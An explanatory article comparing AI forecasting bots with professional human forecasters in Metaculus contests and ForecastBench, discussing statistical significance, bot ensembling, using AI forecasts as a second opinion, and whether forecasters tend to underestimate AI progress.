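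Since 2024, Metaculus has run contests between its professional forecasters and "bots", AI systems that research a question and submit a probability without human help. In the summer 2026 contest, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

The score is Metaculus's peer score with only two competitors, and a gap of 0.26 on that scale is tiny. If the bots gave the actual outcome of a yes/no question a 50% probability, a gap that size would mean the professionals gave it 50.13%.

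The two-sided p-value is 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. This is not the probability that the teams are equally good. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives a 95% interval from the bots being 6.5 points worse to 6 points better. Metaculus would need more than a thousand times as many questions to reliably detect a true gap of 0.26 points.

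In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored 20 points below the professionals, with an interval from 11 to 29 points below. In spring 2026, they scored 1.25 points below, with an interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. These intervals don't overlap, so the bots have almost certainly closed much of the gap, though it is unclear which team is now better.

These contests are a far better test of skill than a yearly AI survey. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring contest, whose questions ranged from gasoline prices to global temperatures and resolved within a few months. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on 198 other questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions didn't help a bot get onto the team. However, the professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts, while the bots had the last hour and a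 half.

Even with 99 fairly independent questions, the ranking depends on how the scores are compared. Metaculus reports that the professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions in spring. If the teams were equally likely to win each question, a count this lopsided would happen less than 1% of the time, so by this measure the professionals won convincingly. But the bots won many of their questions by larger margins, so the average gap was small. The average is the better guide, because counting wins rewards exaggeration. A team whose forecasts are always slightly further from 50% than its opponents' will win most questions, provided it is usually on the right side of 50%.

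Individual rankings are even less reliable. Nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot in spring, but only four did so in summer. Even in spring, the best bot and the best professional scored close enough that they could easily change places on another set of questions. The bot averaged 20.5 (interval 14.4 to 26.5) and the professional averaged 25.3 (interval 18.9 to 31.7).

Other comparisons have also been close. In the spring Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls this a statistical dead heat because the cup had only about fifty questions. By late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, according to de Neufville, who works with Preseen and had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

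The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems now score statistically indistinguishably from superforecasters. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that draws half its questions from data series such as share prices and half from forecasting platforms. The superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the institute has to compare forecasts on different questions by adjusting for difficulty. It warns that this method becomes less reliable over time.

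Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the questions taken from forecasting platforms, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are also data questions. It adds that nobody has established whether the top systems make their own forecasts or mostly repackage market prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but both objections are reasonable. The second matters less for the Metaculus contest, where the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, although a bot could have found a market on the same subject elsewhere.

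### A second opinion from an AI

The practical advantage of AI forecasts is that they are cheap and fast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while public markets cover only a few questions of general interest. Someone who writes their own question about a METR threshold can now get a competent AI forecast almost immediately.

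It is uncertain how good that forecast will be. Alexander considers it an open problem how far the systems' skill carries over to unusual kinds of questions, such as how one event would change the probability of another. Most questions in the Metaculus contests resolve within weeks or months and don't depend on a fast exponential trend. Success in those contests is encouraging evidence that the systems can forecast questions like "Will METR publish a new figure by March?", but weaker evidence that they can forecast the time horizon a year from now.

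The instructions for Metaculus's own bots include the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible for most questions on Metaculus, since about 70% resolve NO. But if a model takes "status quo" to mean the current record, it will forecast far too little growth for a time horizon that doubles every few months. It is better to ask the model to treat the current growth rate as the status quo, or at least to forecast under both readings.

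Combining forecasts from several AI systems helps only up to a point. In spring the best single bot scored 4.5 points below the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 below. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored 12 below. The bots' forecasts are also far from independent. The ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered a survey about the spring contest all used a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-5 in the final forecast. If that model misjudges the pace of AI, the bots will probably make the same mistake.

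An AI forecast is therefore probably most useful for finding mistakes. The forecaster should write down their own credence first, then give the AI the complete resolution criteria but not that credence or a market price. If the two numbers differ by 20 percentage points, the AI's reasons may include a release date or a clause that the forecaster missed. The AI may also have made a mistake, since bot makers report that misread criteria and unusual cases cause some of their bots' worst results. If the AI's explanation relies on a market that the forecaster has already taken into account, its forecast adds very little information.

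### Do forecasters underestimate AI?

The evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress is strongest for the forecasts of 2022. People with excellent records gave, on average, less than a 10% chance to four things that happened within three years. Respondents to the 2025 survey clearly underestimated revenue and scores on Cybench and OSWorld. The spring 2026 panel will probably turn out to have underestimated progress too if METR's record 80% time horizon is anywhere near the faster extrapolations.

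Forecasters have also guessed too high in many cases. The 2025 crowd overestimated SWE-bench Verified and public concern about technology, and Cotra overestimated most benchmarks. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by early September, one had come true. The four misses include predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This is a small list of deliberately bold predictions, so it is weak evidence about people who state careful probabilities. We also can't tell from a bold public statement whether the person who made it was 55% or 99% confident.

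Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *Study from Tel Aviv University*, describes a much larger counterexample from prediction markets, an analysis of 1,014,122 forecasts made on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus over a decade. On average the probabilities were close to how often events happened, but they were systematically too high for technology and military conflicts and too low for elections. This many forecasts can still come from far fewer independent events, but a consistent error in one direction across four platforms deserves to be taken seriously.

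These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of questions. "Technology" covers much more than AI, and many market questions are about whether a company will launch a product or reach a goal by a certain date, which requires somebody to act in time. Benchmark questions are about how high a score will go. The same person could easily underestimate how fast scores rise while overestimating how often companies meet deadlines.

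The groups also differed because most participants in the 2022 tournament had no special interest in AI, while the 2025 survey attracted enthusiasts. The enthusiasts' median forecasts on benchmarks were much better, which could mean that forecasters have learned from earlier surprises, or only that a different group answered. Nobody gave the 2025 questions to the 2022 participants, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

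Raising every AI forecast in response would be a mistake. Increasing every expected gain in the median forecasts for 2025 by a third would have made them more accurate on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, but less accurate on RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath and public concern. Updating the starting value for revenue, by contrast, would have removed almost half of the survey's largest error without making any other forecast worse.
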